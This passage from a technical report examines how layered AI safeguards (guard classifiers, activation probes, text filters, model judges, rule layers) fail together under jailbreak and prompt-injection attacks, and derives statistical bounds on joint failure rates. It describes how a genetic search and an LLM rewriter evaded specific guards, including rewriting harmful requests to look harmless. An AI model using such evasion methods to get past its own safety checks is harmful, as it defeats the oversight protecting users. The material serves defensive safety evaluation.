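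The experiment would need several pairs of base models, because any one pair might be unusual. It would also need thousands of prompts, because a difference of 0.5 percentage points is only 2 or 3 prompts in 500. A second version could train the classifiers on the generators' own safety examples, to compare the effect of shared data with that of a shared base model.

Chang and colleagues have released their safety-trained models with labels for each prompt, and the base models are public, so the main work left is to train the classifiers. The result would apply to models with up to a billion parameters, and someone would still have to test whether it holds for larger ones.

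### What to ask about lineage

The integrator should put these questions to both suppliers:

- Which exact model and version did you start from, and what was that model built from? The answer should go back to a pretraining run. A repository's lineage field may not be enough: on Hugging Face, the one for Llama Guard 4 lists only compressed versions, and the text of the card names the base.
- Had the starting model already been trained to refuse? If so, the classifier may have inherited part of that training as well as the pretraining.
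- Did you train on the other component's answers or verdicts, or on the same safety datasets?
- Will you tell us if the base changes?

Some suppliers won't disclose which base model a hosted model was built from, and public information can be incomplete. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

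If the generator and the classifier share a base model, the integrator has good reason to test that pair early and to distrust any claim that their failures are independent. But φ can't be determined from a shared base, nor is the product rule's 0.4% justified just because the bases differ. The upper bound that assumes nothing about dependence is 5% in both cases.

If two classifiers have the same miss rate and false refusal rate, it makes sense to prefer the one whose base model differs from the generator's, but a large difference in miss rate matters more.

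## What tests of combined safeguards have found

Few published tests measure how often two safeguards fail together, and most of those date from 2026. Two come closest to the integrator's problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around a chat model, first one at a time and then connected. Yang tested five gates for AI agents on the same list of dangerous actions. Their results seem at first to conflict on whether combining different kinds of safeguard helps.

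### Seven safeguards around two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed posted their study in August 2026 and revised it in November. They used two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. They made Vicuna the main target because it refuses less than Llama-2, and they needed failures in order to compare how the safeguards fail. The figures below are for Vicuna unless stated otherwise.

The seven safeguards were:

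- a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters, which checks both requests and answers
- two probes on the model's activations, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer
- a filter for improbable-looking text and another for unusual tokens
- a system prompt that reminds the model to refuse
- the safeguard described earlier that alters several copies of each prompt and returns an answer from the majority (the "voting" safeguard here)

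For each of 100 harmful behaviours, a genetic search looked for a prompt that worked on the bare model. It then searched again against each safeguard, starting from the prompts it had found for the bare model. The attacker knew which safeguard it faced. Three repetitions with different random seeds made 300 attempts per safeguard. A language model graded each distinct answer five times, and the majority grade was used.

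The bare model gave harmful answers on 74% of attempts. The guard reduced this to 3% and the voting safeguard to 65%. With any of the other five in place, the rate was between 72% and 75%, so they gave no measurable protection.

Some of those five had performed well against other attacks. The filter for improbable text blocked all 100 prompts that carried a ready-made nonsense suffix, but none of the fluent prompts produced by the genetic search. The middle-layer probe caught 89 of 100 plain harmful requests and none of the attacked ones.

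### How much agreement the attack produces by itself

Alotaibi and Ahmed computed the failure correlation φ across behaviours for all 21 pairs of safeguards. For the 15 pairs without the guard, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. In the running example, a φ of 0.6 would mean a joint failure rate of about 3.9%, so these safeguards' weaknesses seem to overlap badly.

But the attack can produce that much agreement with no safeguards at all. When the genetic search attacks the bare model twice, it tends to succeed on the same behaviours both times. Across three runs, the pairwise correlations were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with a mean of 0.620. The study uses this agreement between runs as its control. The φ for a pair of safeguards is evidence of a shared weakness only if it exceeds the control.

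Five pairs exceeded 0.620, by at most 0.026. The three estimates of the control differed by up to 0.094, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide, so no pair clearly stood out.

This makes sense given what each score measures. A safeguard "fails" here when the model gives a harmful answer with that safeguard in place. If neither of two safeguards does anything, comparing them amounts to comparing two attacks on the same unprotected model. The φ in the running example is different because it relates the generator's failures to the classifier's misses.

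The control also needs several runs. After two runs on Vicuna, no pair exceeded it, and the third run lowered it enough to put five pairs above. On Llama-2 the three estimates were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, too scattered to compare anything with. (Grading noise was a small part of the problem. Two separate sets of grades for the same answers agreed at 0.926.)

An integrator that receives a φ should ask whether the attacker wrote new prompts for each safeguard. If so, the integrator needs the φ measured with no safeguard present.

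### The part that difficulty explains

The runs agree largely because some harmful behaviours are easier to get out of the model than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the bare model's failure rate on each behaviour as a measure of its difficulty. When they controlled for it, the average correlation (φ) of the 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171.

They also fitted a statistical model in which each behaviour has its own difficulty and the safeguards otherwise fail independently. That model predicted an average φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. Eckhardt and Lee explained joint failures in computer programs the same way, and their explanation seems to work fairly well here too.

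However, the share varies, so an integrator can't assume the same figure for their own system. With the first method it was 34% on Llama-2, and 48% on Vicuna when a different kind of attacker wrote the prompts.

### The guard and the generator on 800 shared prompts

Another part of the study is much closer to the running example's four-cell table. In one of the three runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from all eight searches (one against the bare model and one against each safeguard). They then sent every prompt to the bare model and through each safeguard.

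They don't set out the guard's results as a table, but their figures are enough to fill one in, give or take rounding:

| | Guard admits | Guard blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers harmfully | 11 | 577 | 588 |
| Model gives no harmful answer | 3 | 209 | 212 |
| Total | 14 | 786 | 800 |

The model failed on 73.5% of the prompts and the guard let through 1.75%. The product rule gives

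73.5% × 1.75% ≈ 1.3%, or about 10 prompts in 800

The actual number was about 11, so the product rule did well. (The guard also checks answers, so some of its blocks may have come after the model replied.)

This is a weak test of independence, though. Only 14 prompts got past the guard, so the joint count couldn't have been higher than 14, or 1.36 times the product. When a generator fails on most prompts, the classifier's miss rate on those prompts can't be much higher than its overall miss rate. When a generator fails on only 8% of prompts, as in the running example, the joint rate can be as much as 12.5 times the product. An integrator whose generator usually refuses can therefore infer little from the close match on Vicuna.

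The same test on Llama-2 shows that a block rate can be misleading. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the pattern of harmful answers was almost the same as with no safeguard (φ = 0.965). The filter for unusual tokens blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would otherwise have produced harmful answers.

### The same guard against a different attacker

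The second attacker in the study by Alotaibi and Ahmed was the language model mentioned earlier, which rewrites its own prompts. It succeeded on 22% of attempts against the model alone and 19.3% with the guard in place. The guard stopped nearly all of the genetic search's successes, but it reduced this attacker's success rate by only about an eighth.

Suppose an integrator had tested the guard only against the genetic search and wanted to predict the second result. The paper doesn't make this calculation, but it is simple:

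- Under the genetic search, the guard's pass rate was 3% / 74%, or about 4%.
- The second attacker's success rate against the bare model was 22%.
- Multiplying gives 4% × 22%, or about 0.9%.

The measured rate was about 21 times higher.

The searches were separate, so the attacker wrote different prompts once the guard was in place, and the 19.3% is not a joint failure rate on shared prompts. The gap reflects both a different kind of prompt and adaptation to the guard, and the integrator's real attackers can also change their prompts and adapt in these ways.

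Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to the prompts each attacker produces. The genetic search surrounds a harmful request with stock sentences, which the guard flags as a jailbreak attempt. The language model rewrites the request itself until it looks harmless. Of the 64 attempts in which at least one attacker got past the guard, the language model alone succeeded in 55, the genetic search alone in 6, and both in 3.

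### The safeguards connected

Alotaibi and Ahmed then used the genetic search to attack several combinations as complete systems:

| Connected safeguards | Predicted from separate tests | Measured | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
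| Unusual-token filter and voting | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The prediction is the share of behaviours on which every member failed in its own test. Unlike the product rule, it accounts for overlap between the members' failures. It was still 7 to 10 percentage points too low for all five combinations without the guard, and none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance.

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. All six safeguards together beat the best single one by only 7 points, compared with the 17 predicted from the separate tests. The combination also fell short of the prediction on Llama-2, where the six connected safeguards failed on 6.3% of attempts instead of the predicted 1.3%. The strongest safeguard alone failed on 5.3%.

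An earlier version of the study found the opposite. Separate tests of the six safeguards predicted a rate of 19%, but the search found no working prompt against the connected system for any of the 100 behaviours. That version used different thresholds, and its filter for unusual tokens stopped many more attacks. Still, the reversal is a reason to be careful with a very low measured rate, which may only mean that the search wasn't good enough.

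Adding six safeguards to the guard lowered the attack success rate from 3.0% to 2.3%, a difference of two attempts in 300, but more than tripled the false refusals. The guard alone stopped 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, while the connected system stopped 83%, more than the 60% predicted from separate tests. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, 398 went unanswered.

### Rules and model judges on 560 actions

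Yang's simpler study, from October 2026, gave the same fixed list of proposed actions to the four model judges described earlier and to a layer of 174 rules that search for patterns in the text. The list included the 560 actions that a gate should block. Nobody rewrote the actions to evade the gates. The study assumes the agent is already compromised, so there is no jailbreak rate to combine with the gates' miss rates.

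Because all the gates judged the same actions, we can simply count the joint misses. Counting a request for human review as a catch:

| Pair | Missed by each | Product | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rules and Claude Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

Each of these two judges missed about half of the actions that the other missed. Misses were clearly correlated in all six pairs of judges, but in none of the four pairs that combined the rules with a judge. Using judges from different vendors made little difference to the correlation. The misses of a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, correlated with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic judges about as strongly as the Anthropic judges' misses correlated with each other.

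Yang also looked at what a new gate adds to three existing judges. The totals cover all four ways to choose three judges out of four, this time counting reviews as misses. Adding the fourth judge caught 22 actions that the other three had let through, while adding the rule layer caught 86.

A gate's own miss rate was a poor guide to this. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any three judges had missed, while a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of the actions by itself, caught 9. The cloud rules are a real case of the problem in the earlier example with ordinary and hard requests, where a component's attested rate improves but the joint rate barely changes.

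### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts a joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it, called *multiplication-equivalent layers*. Each imaginary layer misses at the geometric mean of the real miss rates. For two layers,

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(√(p1p2))

The Haiku and Opus judges together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges of the same quality (ln(0.052) / ln(0.105)). For the rule layer and the Opus judge, the figure is about 2.1.

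Two layers that fail independently give exactly 2. If one layer's misses are all among the other's, the result is 1 when the miss rates are equal and somewhat more when they aren't, so it should come with that minimum. In the running example, with the jailbreak rate and the miss rate as p1 and p2:

| Prompts defeating both (*x*) | Joint failure rate | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 2 |
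| 5 | 1% | 1.67 |
| 10 | 2% | 1.42 |
| 25 | 5% | 1.09 |

The company can launch only if its generator and classifier together provide as much protection as at least 1.67 independent layers. If their failures overlapped as much as those of the Haiku and Opus judges, the joint failure rate would be about 2.6%.

With reviews counted as misses, any two of the four judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four together to only 1.65. The rules combined with one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

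The measure is easy to misread because it doesn't reflect how well each layer blocks attacks. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks get a perfect score of 2, even though a quarter of attacks get past both.

### Why Yang doesn't call the rules independent

The rule layer's misses had almost no correlation with the judges' misses, but a small test can easily fail to detect a real correlation. Yang therefore ran a test that required evidence of independence, with limits chosen before the test but after seeing results from an earlier set of judge verdicts.

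The test used the *odds ratio*, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules also missed, divided by the odds that it misses one the rules caught. The ratio is 1 if the rules and the judge fail independently. To pass, a pair's 90% interval had to lie entirely between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed once Yang corrected for testing several pairs. The interval was 0.56 to 2.32 for the rules and the Haiku judge, and 0.31 to 10.02 for the rules and the GPT-5.5 judge, which missed very few actions.

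All four pairs did pass an easier test, which required only that φ be below 0.30. But two judges with an odds ratio of 8.5 also passed, though their misses were obviously related, so Yang rejected that test. If 560 actions and a near-perfect match with the product rule aren't enough to establish independence, an integrator is unlikely to establish it with 500 prompts.

The rule layer also did much worse on unfamiliar material. It missed about 6% of the actions in two of the three collections, but its developers had tuned the rules on one of them and added rules in response to the other. In the third, which covers areas such as cloud identity and software supply chains, it missed 52.9% (46 of 87). At that rate, it would let through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two failed independently.

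Yang also tested the rules and judges on 558 pieces of risky code from another team. The rules missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. When the rules were paired with a judge, their misses were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. The near-zero correlation in the main results may therefore be partly due to the actions on the list.

### Other joint measurements from 2026

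Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested guards alone and in combination on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They report how much each guard reduced the success of five attacks, on average. We can turn those reductions into the share of attack success that remained and compare it with the product, which they don't do:

| Guards | Left by the first | Left by the second | Product | Left by both |
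|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard and WildGuard, reading answers | 33.0% | 29.2% | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| WildGuard and GuardReasoner, reading answers | 29.2% | 32.8% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Prompt Guard and WildGuard, reading requests | 46.0% | 20.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Prompt Guard and a filter for improbable text, reading requests | 46.0% | 80.8% | 37.2% | 30.4% |

In the first three rows, where both guards are trained safety classifiers, more attacks got through than the product rule predicts. In the last row fewer did, which suggests that the filter caught attacks that Prompt Guard missed. That pair still let through far more attacks than the others because the filter is weak. As in the earlier example, two good guards that miss many of the same attacks can block more attacks than a complementary pair with one weak guard.

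These comparisons are rough. Luo and Han count a harmful goal as reached if any attempt worked, and the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 80 depending on the attack. Multiplying rates averaged over several attacks can also create or hide a gap.

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. The defences were tested in 66 configurations on the same tasks. Three of the combinations let through at most 0.4% of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but attacks the researchers wrote for each complete combination succeeded 8% to 11% of the time.

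One of the three, with four defences, had stopped every fixed attack, but it completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, compared with 32 for the undefended agent. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between defences. For example, one defence adds a marker to outside text so that the agent will distrust it. It also added the marker to a file's ID number, and the agent then couldn't find the file. A low attack success rate may only mean that the system has stopped working, so the integrator should look at it together with performance on harmless requests.

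Large panels of models can overlap badly too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on a labelling task that had nothing to do with safeguards. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independence predicts fewer than one. With an average φ of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. (That figure comes from a formula for effective sample size, so it isn't comparable with Yang's layers.)

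### Which disagreements are real

Yang found that the failure rates of rules and a judge nearly multiply, while Alotaibi and Ahmed found no benefit from pairing two safeguards, even very different ones. Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because most of the safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's pairs stopped almost none of the attacks on Vicuna and so could add almost nothing to any partner. The one strong safeguard, the guard, wasn't in any of the four pairs.

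The rest is probably real, and the most likely cause seems to be the attacker. Yang's list wasn't written to get past these gates, while the genetic search was looking for prompts that would pass. The filter for improbable text shows how much this can matter. Like the rule layer, it examines the surface of the text and not the meaning. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had tested it only on the nonsense suffix, it would have looked like an excellent addition to any classifier. Yang acknowledges that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and nobody has yet tested the rules and judges together against such an attacker.

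The two studies' correlations are not comparable. Yang notes that the judges' φ values are about the same size as those in the earlier version of the other study, which were between 0.30 and 0.75, but I think this is mostly a coincidence. The judges' values compare verdicts on identical actions, so they need no control for the attack. The other study's values compare separate attacks on one model, and the later control showed that two such attacks can correlate at 0.62 with no safeguard present.

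According to both studies, nobody can say exactly how much of the dependence comes from difficulty. Yang's estimates of this share range from 32% to 62%, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts reviews. Both studies also recommend testing the connected system before relying on it.

### When a safeguard almost never fails

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the six pairs that include the guard had φ values between 0.01 and 0.11, far below all the others. These low values don't show that the guard fails independently. It failed on only 3% of attempts, and as an earlier section showed, a pair with such unequal failure rates can't have a high φ even if the failures overlap completely.

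Estimates based on so few failures also vary widely, even when the same guard is compared with itself under the same attack. On Vicuna, the guard's results in one run correlated with its results in another at 0.656, 0.656 and 0.313. On Llama-2, where it failed on about 1% of attempts, the three correlations were −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704.

If the classifier in the running example had missed only 1 of the 500 prompts instead of 25, φ could take only two values. It would be about 0.15 if that prompt was one of the 40 that jailbroke the generator, and about −0.01 if it was one of the other 460. A single prompt would therefore determine whether the pair looked dependent. If the classifier had missed none, φ would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

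A generator that rarely fails causes the same problem, which is why the Llama-2 comparisons were so unstable. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that this kind of analysis works only when safeguards are weak, and they leave the problem unsolved. They suggest running two easy checks first: whether the attack sometimes succeeds against the undefended model, and whether that model answers a reasonable share of harmless prompts.

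The integrator has less need for φ when a safeguard is strong. As shown earlier, it could launch on the bound alone if the classifier had at most 1 miss in 500 and real attackers resembled the ones in the test. Testing stronger and more varied attacks is therefore probably more useful than estimating φ more precisely.

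## Tightening the bound with partial information

The company in the running example can't launch on its two attested rates alone, because they allow a joint failure rate of up to 5% and its limit is 1%. More information can lower that 5% bound, even if nobody has counted the joint failures. Some of this information is ordinary test data, such as separate rates for each type of attack. The rest is judgment about how the failures are related, and if that judgment is wrong, the bound can be wrong too, even if the testing was careful. The methods below are ordered from those that assume nothing about dependence to those that assume the most.

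### Separate rates for each stratum

A *stratum* is a class of requests, such as one language or one type of attack. If both suppliers report their rates stratum by stratum, the integrator can take the smaller rate in each stratum and average the results:

joint failure rate ≤ Σ wₛ × min(p1ₛ, p2ₛ)

Here wₛ is the share of attacks in stratum *s*, and p1ₛ and p2ₛ are the jailbreak rate and miss rate within it. This applies the dependence-free bound to each stratum separately, so it still requires no assumption about dependence.

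Suppose half of the attack prompts use elaborate role-play and the other half are bland paraphrases:

| Attack | Share | Jailbreak rate | Miss rate | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 50% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Paraphrase | 50% | 2% | 9% | 2% |
| All | 100% | 8% | 5% | 1.5% |

The overall rates are still 8% and 5%, but the bound falls from 5% to 1.5% because most of the classifier's misses are on paraphrases, which rarely jailbreak the generator.

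Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems*, studied bounds of this kind for pairs of programs, including systems built from off-the-shelf parts. They found that the bounds depend heavily on how much each program's failure rate varies between classes of input, and on how finely the records break that rate down by class. In some cases the upper bound is very close to the true failure rate.

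The results for Prompt Guard in the survey by Wang and colleagues are an extreme case. Suppose half the attacks are jailbreaks collected online and half are harmful requests in Bengali. Prompt Guard then misses 50% of all attacks and the generator fails on 6.1%, so from these two rates alone, the joint rate could be anything from 0% to 6.1%. But Prompt Guard blocked every online jailbreak and no Bengali request. The joint rate is therefore 0% for the online jailbreaks and 4.4%, the generator's failure rate, for the Bengali requests, which makes it exactly 2.2% overall.

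The gain is smaller but still useful in Yang's test of gates for AI agents. The rule layer missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions and the Claude Opus judge missed 59, so there could be at most 59 joint misses (10.5%). Counting each of the three collections separately lowers that limit. The rules missed 8 actions in one collection, 21 in another and 46 in the third, where Yang's figures imply that the judge missed only 1. So there could be at most 8 + 21 + 1 = 30 joint misses (5.4%). The actual number was 7.

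### When strata don't help

The bound stays the same if one component has the lower rate in every stratum. In the earlier example with 90% ordinary and 10% hard requests, the classifier has the lower rate in both classes (1% and 41%, against 2% and 62% for the generator), so the bound is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%

which is just the classifier's overall miss rate again. The bound falls only if there are strata in which the generator does better than the classifier. Unfortunately, when difficulty is shared, the same requests are hard for both components, and one component may well do better throughout.

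Both suppliers have to report their rates by stratum. If only the generator's supplier does, the classifier could still have made all 25 of its misses on prompts that jailbroke the generator, and the bound stays at 5%. Suppliers can already put these rates in CycloneDX's field for the slice of test data. They also need to sort prompts the same way. If one supplier files a Bengali role-play under "role-play" and the other files it under "Bengali", their strata don't match.

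Splitting the strata further can lower the bound calculated from the test results but never raise it. If every prompt is its own stratum, the smaller of the two rates is 1 when both components failed and 0 otherwise, so the sum is *x*. An integrator with results for each prompt from both suppliers can therefore count *x* directly. Strata are useful when the suppliers will release totals by category but not individual results.

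### Reweighting to the integrator's own traffic

The weights should be the shares of each kind of attack that the application will receive, which may differ from the shares in the test set. With the role-play and paraphrase rates above, the figures change as follows:

| Share of paraphrases | Jailbreak rate | Miss rate | Bound from overall rates | Bound by stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
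| 50% | 8% | 5% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 3.2% | 8.2% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

The company may not know its mix of attacks. Its logs can help, but a log of blocked requests leaves out the attacks that nothing detected. The company can instead use the highest bound of any stratum, here 2%, which holds for every mix, including the one produced by an attacker who notices that paraphrases work better and sends nothing else. This bound doesn't cover an attacker who searches for better paraphrases than those in the test, because the rates within the stratum would then change.

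Sampling error can cancel the gain. Suppose that, rounded to whole prompts, the generator failed on 35 role-plays and 5 paraphrases, and the classifier missed 3 role-plays and 22 paraphrases. If both components received the same 500 prompts, *x* is at most the sum of the smaller count in each stratum, 3 + 5 = 8. If the test set also has the same mix as the traffic, the exact binomial method gives a 95% upper limit of 2.9%, compared with 6.9% without strata. The company may choose the strata after seeing the results, because *x* can't exceed this sum for any grouping of the prompts.

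Reweighting takes more data, because each stratum needs its own upper limit and the strata have to share the 5% chance of error. With two strata of 250 prompts, the limits are 3.5% for role-play and 4.6% for paraphrases, or 4.0% on average at equal weights. With ten strata of 50 prompts, each limit would be about 10% even if one of the two components had no failures in each stratum, which is worse than the 6.9% limit without strata. Adding up separate limits is a cautious method, and there are more efficient ones, but small strata are a problem for all of them. An integrator should probably use a few large strata in which it has reason to expect different components to be strong.

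It is tempting to go further and multiply the two rates within each stratum. In the role-play example this gives

0.5 × (14% × 1%) + 0.5 × (2% × 9%) = 0.16%

But this assumes that failures are independent within each stratum, and requests of one type can still vary widely in difficulty. Yang checked whether differences between the three collections explained why the judges missed the same actions. If they fully explained it, controlling for collection would have lowered the odds ratio for the Haiku and Opus judges to about 1, but it only fell from 15.2 to 12.8.

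### Joint failure rates for pairs of layers

With three or more layers, the integrator can use any pair that someone has tested together. All the layers can't fail more often than two of them do:

P(all fail) ≤ the smallest P(both fail) of any pair

Suppose the company adds a second input classifier from the same supplier, and it misses 7% of the prompts. The bound from the individual rates stays at 5%. But the supplier can run its two classifiers on the same prompts without access to the generator. If exactly 6 of the 500 prompts get past both classifiers, the joint failure rate of all three layers is at most 1.2%, whatever the generator does.

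Yang's results show how much one good pair can help. These are the numbers of joint misses among the 560 actions, counting reviews as misses:

| Layers | Limit from the best single layer | Limit from the best pair | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four judges | 55 | 27 | 19 |
| Four judges and the rules | 55 | 7 | 2 |

If two safeguards fail together about as often as the better one fails when used by itself, adding the weaker one provides almost no extra protection. This may well be true of two classifiers from the same supplier. The pair also has to receive the same inputs in the test as in the application.

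Pairwise rates also improve the limit on false refusals. Suppose the generator refuses 6% of harmless requests and the two classifiers block 4% and 5%. Together they stop at most 15%. If the two classifiers block the same request 3% of the time, and the generator and the first classifier overlap on 2%, the limit falls to

6% + 4% + 5% − 3% − 2% = 10%

With three layers, the integrator may subtract two of the three overlaps but not all three. If all three layers stop a request, the sum counts it three times. Subtracting two overlaps leaves it counted once, while subtracting three would leave it out. Statisticians call this Hunter's inequality. It holds only for layers that block or refuse, not for those that change what the other layers receive.

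### A ceiling on difficulty

The difficulty model from an earlier section assumes that the two failures are independent on each request. Under this model, if no request is very hard, the joint failure rate can exceed the product of the two individual rates by only a limited amount.

Bishop and Strigini (2014) worked this out in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*. For Eckhardt and Lee's case of two programs with the same difficulty θ(*x*) on each input *x*, their result is

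joint failure rate ≤ highest θ × failure rate of one program

The joint failure rate is the average of θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), and replacing one factor with its highest value cannot lower that average.

For two unlike layers, the joint failure rate is the average of g(*x*) × c(*x*), the generator's and the classifier's chances of failing on request *x*. The same argument gives two bounds, and the integrator can use the smaller:

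joint failure rate ≤ min(highest g × p2, highest c × p1)

In the example with 90% ordinary and 10% hard requests, multiplying each layer's overall failure rate by the other layer's failure rate on hard requests gives 5% × 62% = 3.1% and 8% × 41% ≈ 3.3%. The bound is the smaller product, 3.1%. The strata bound was 5%, and the true rate is about 2.6%.

Knowing the lowest difficulty helps too. Bishop and Strigini derive a tighter bound from both ends of the range, and for two unlike layers it becomes

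joint failure rate ≤ highest g × p2 − lowest c × (highest g − p1)

Here the bound is 3.1% − 1% × (62% − 8%) = 2.56%, which equals the true rate because the example has only two levels of difficulty. Bishop and Strigini point out that, counterintuitively, the bound tightens when the easiest inputs are *less* easy. This happens because the classifier's total number of misses is fixed, so more misses on easy requests leave fewer for hard ones.

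A ceiling gives a tight bound if difficulty varies little. Bishop and Strigini use an analysis of about 3,000 programs written for a simple mathematical problem, in which the share of programs that failed ranged from 10% on the easiest input to 23% on the hardest. If a single program fails 14% of the time on average, the 23% ceiling alone limits the rate at which two programs fail together to 3.2%. Adding the 10% floor lowers the limit to 2.3%, compared with 2.0% under independence.

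Jailbreaks vary much more than that in how often they work. If some prompt always works, the highest g is 100% and the bound goes back to 5%. Bishop and Strigini reach the same conclusion for programs: if the highest difficulty could be 1, a pair of programs may be no better than one. If the highest g is 90%, the bound falls only to 4.5%, and in the experiment by Chang and colleagues some prompts broke a model at least 90% of the time. If the application runs the generator without randomness, nearly every prompt either always works or never does, so a single successful jailbreak puts the highest g at or near 100%.

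Whether the independence assumption holds depends on what the classifier reads. For a given request, an input classifier's verdict is usually fixed, so it is independent of any randomness in the generator's answer. The assumption is doubtful for an output classifier. If the generator sometimes answers a request in plain text and sometimes in code, the answers in code may be more likely both to be harmful and to get past the classifier.

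### Allowing for a few requests that always work

The ceiling can tolerate some exceptions. Suppose the generator fails at most 62% of the time on 99% of requests, but the other 1% always work. In the worst case, the classifier misses all of that 1%, and its remaining misses, 4% of all requests, fall where the generator fails 62% of the time:

1% × 100% + 4% × 62% ≈ 3.5%

If 5% of requests always work, the same calculation gives 5%, and the ceiling has become useless.

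This is a small case of a method that Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2014) describe in *A conservative bound for the probability of failure*. They call it *bin-filling*, and it suits an assessor who has failure rates by class for one layer but only an overall rate for the other:

1. Sort the classes ("bins") by the first layer's failure rate, with the highest at the top.
2. Assume that the second layer always fails in the top class, then in the next, until its overall rate is used up.
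3. Multiply the two rates within each class and add up the results, weighted by the size of each class.

Their example is a reactor with two protection systems, one of which contains software. The software fails on 1 demand in 1,000 overall, but nobody knows how those failures are spread across the classes of demand. Bin-filling gives an upper bound on the joint failure rate of about 7.3 per million demands, roughly eleven times the rate for software that fails equally often in every class. The overall rates alone give a bound of about 466 per million. An assessor with too many classes can merge some of them and assign the merged class the highest failure rate among them, which keeps the bound valid.

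Bin-filling requires the first layer's failure rate to be the same for every demand in a class. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable for hardware, where the rate depends mainly on which equipment has to work, but not for software, which may fail on one demand and not on another that looks the same. They recommend the methods of Popov and colleagues when both layers contain software. A generator and a classifier are both software in this sense. We can infer little about the most effective role-play prompt from the average jailbreak rate for role-play, so the integrator can't simply use attested averages as ceilings.

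An integrator can't easily estimate the true ceiling either. Bishop and Strigini acknowledge that no credible way yet exists to estimate difficulty for a specific safety application. An integrator could send each of the 500 prompts to the generator many times and record the highest success rate, but the hardest request that users will send may not be among the 500, and attackers look for such requests on purpose. A difficulty ceiling is therefore more useful for explaining a low measured joint rate than for guaranteeing one in advance.

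### Confidence that dependence is no worse than independence

Instead of estimating difficulty, the integrator could ask an expert how likely it is that the product rule is safe. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) show how to use such an opinion in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*. (A "pfd" is a probability of failure on demand, and a 1-out-of-2 system needs only one of its two channels to work.)

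The idea came from discussions with engineers involved in licensing a two-channel protection system. The system was allowed to fail at most once in a million demands. The claimed failure rates for the channels were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, whose product is exactly one in a million. The argument was that both claims were pessimistic enough to make up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this weighs pessimism about the channels against optimism about how they fail together, when neither has been quantified.

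They ask the assessor for one number, the probability *d* that the failures are worse than independent, meaning that the joint rate is higher than the product. If it isn't, the joint rate is at most p1p2. If it is, the rate is still no higher than the smaller of the two. So the expected joint failure rate satisfies

expected rate ≤ (1 − d) × p1p2 + d × min(p1, p2)

The question is about "not worse than independent" rather than exact independence because exact independence is a single point in a continuous range, and nobody could reasonably be 90% sure of it.

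With a doubt of 10%, the running example gives

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.86%

This is below the company's limit, and stays there as long as the doubt is under about 13%. But so little doubt would be hard to justify, because shared difficulty normally leads to positive dependence. An assessor who has read the experiments with programs and safeguards might put the doubt at 80%, and the expected rate could then be as high as 4.1%.

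The result is also an average over the rates the assessor thinks possible, so the actual rate could be higher. With a doubt of 10%, there may be a 10% chance that the joint rate is above 1%, and it could be as high as 5%. A company that has resolved not to exceed 1% must decide whether to accept that chance. The formula also treats the two attested rates as exact. If the company instead uses the upper ends of their confidence intervals, 10.7% and 7.3%, the result stays within 1% only if the doubt is no more than about 3%.

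The assessor can revise the bound after testing the two layers together. Littlewood and Povyakalo give an example in which each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the initial doubt is 10%. The expected joint failure rate is at most about 100 per million before testing and 21 per million after 2,000 demands without a joint failure.

The calculation has to consider more than the possibility that the joint rate equals the smaller of the two rates, because tests would soon expose a rate that high. The worst case after *N* successful tests is an intermediate rate *z*, low enough to have escaped notice. The bound is the highest value, for *z* between p1p2 and min(p1, p2), of

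[p1p2(1 − p1p2)ᴺ(1 − d) + z(1 − z)ᴺd] / [(1 − p1p2)ᴺ(1 − d) + (1 − z)ᴺd]

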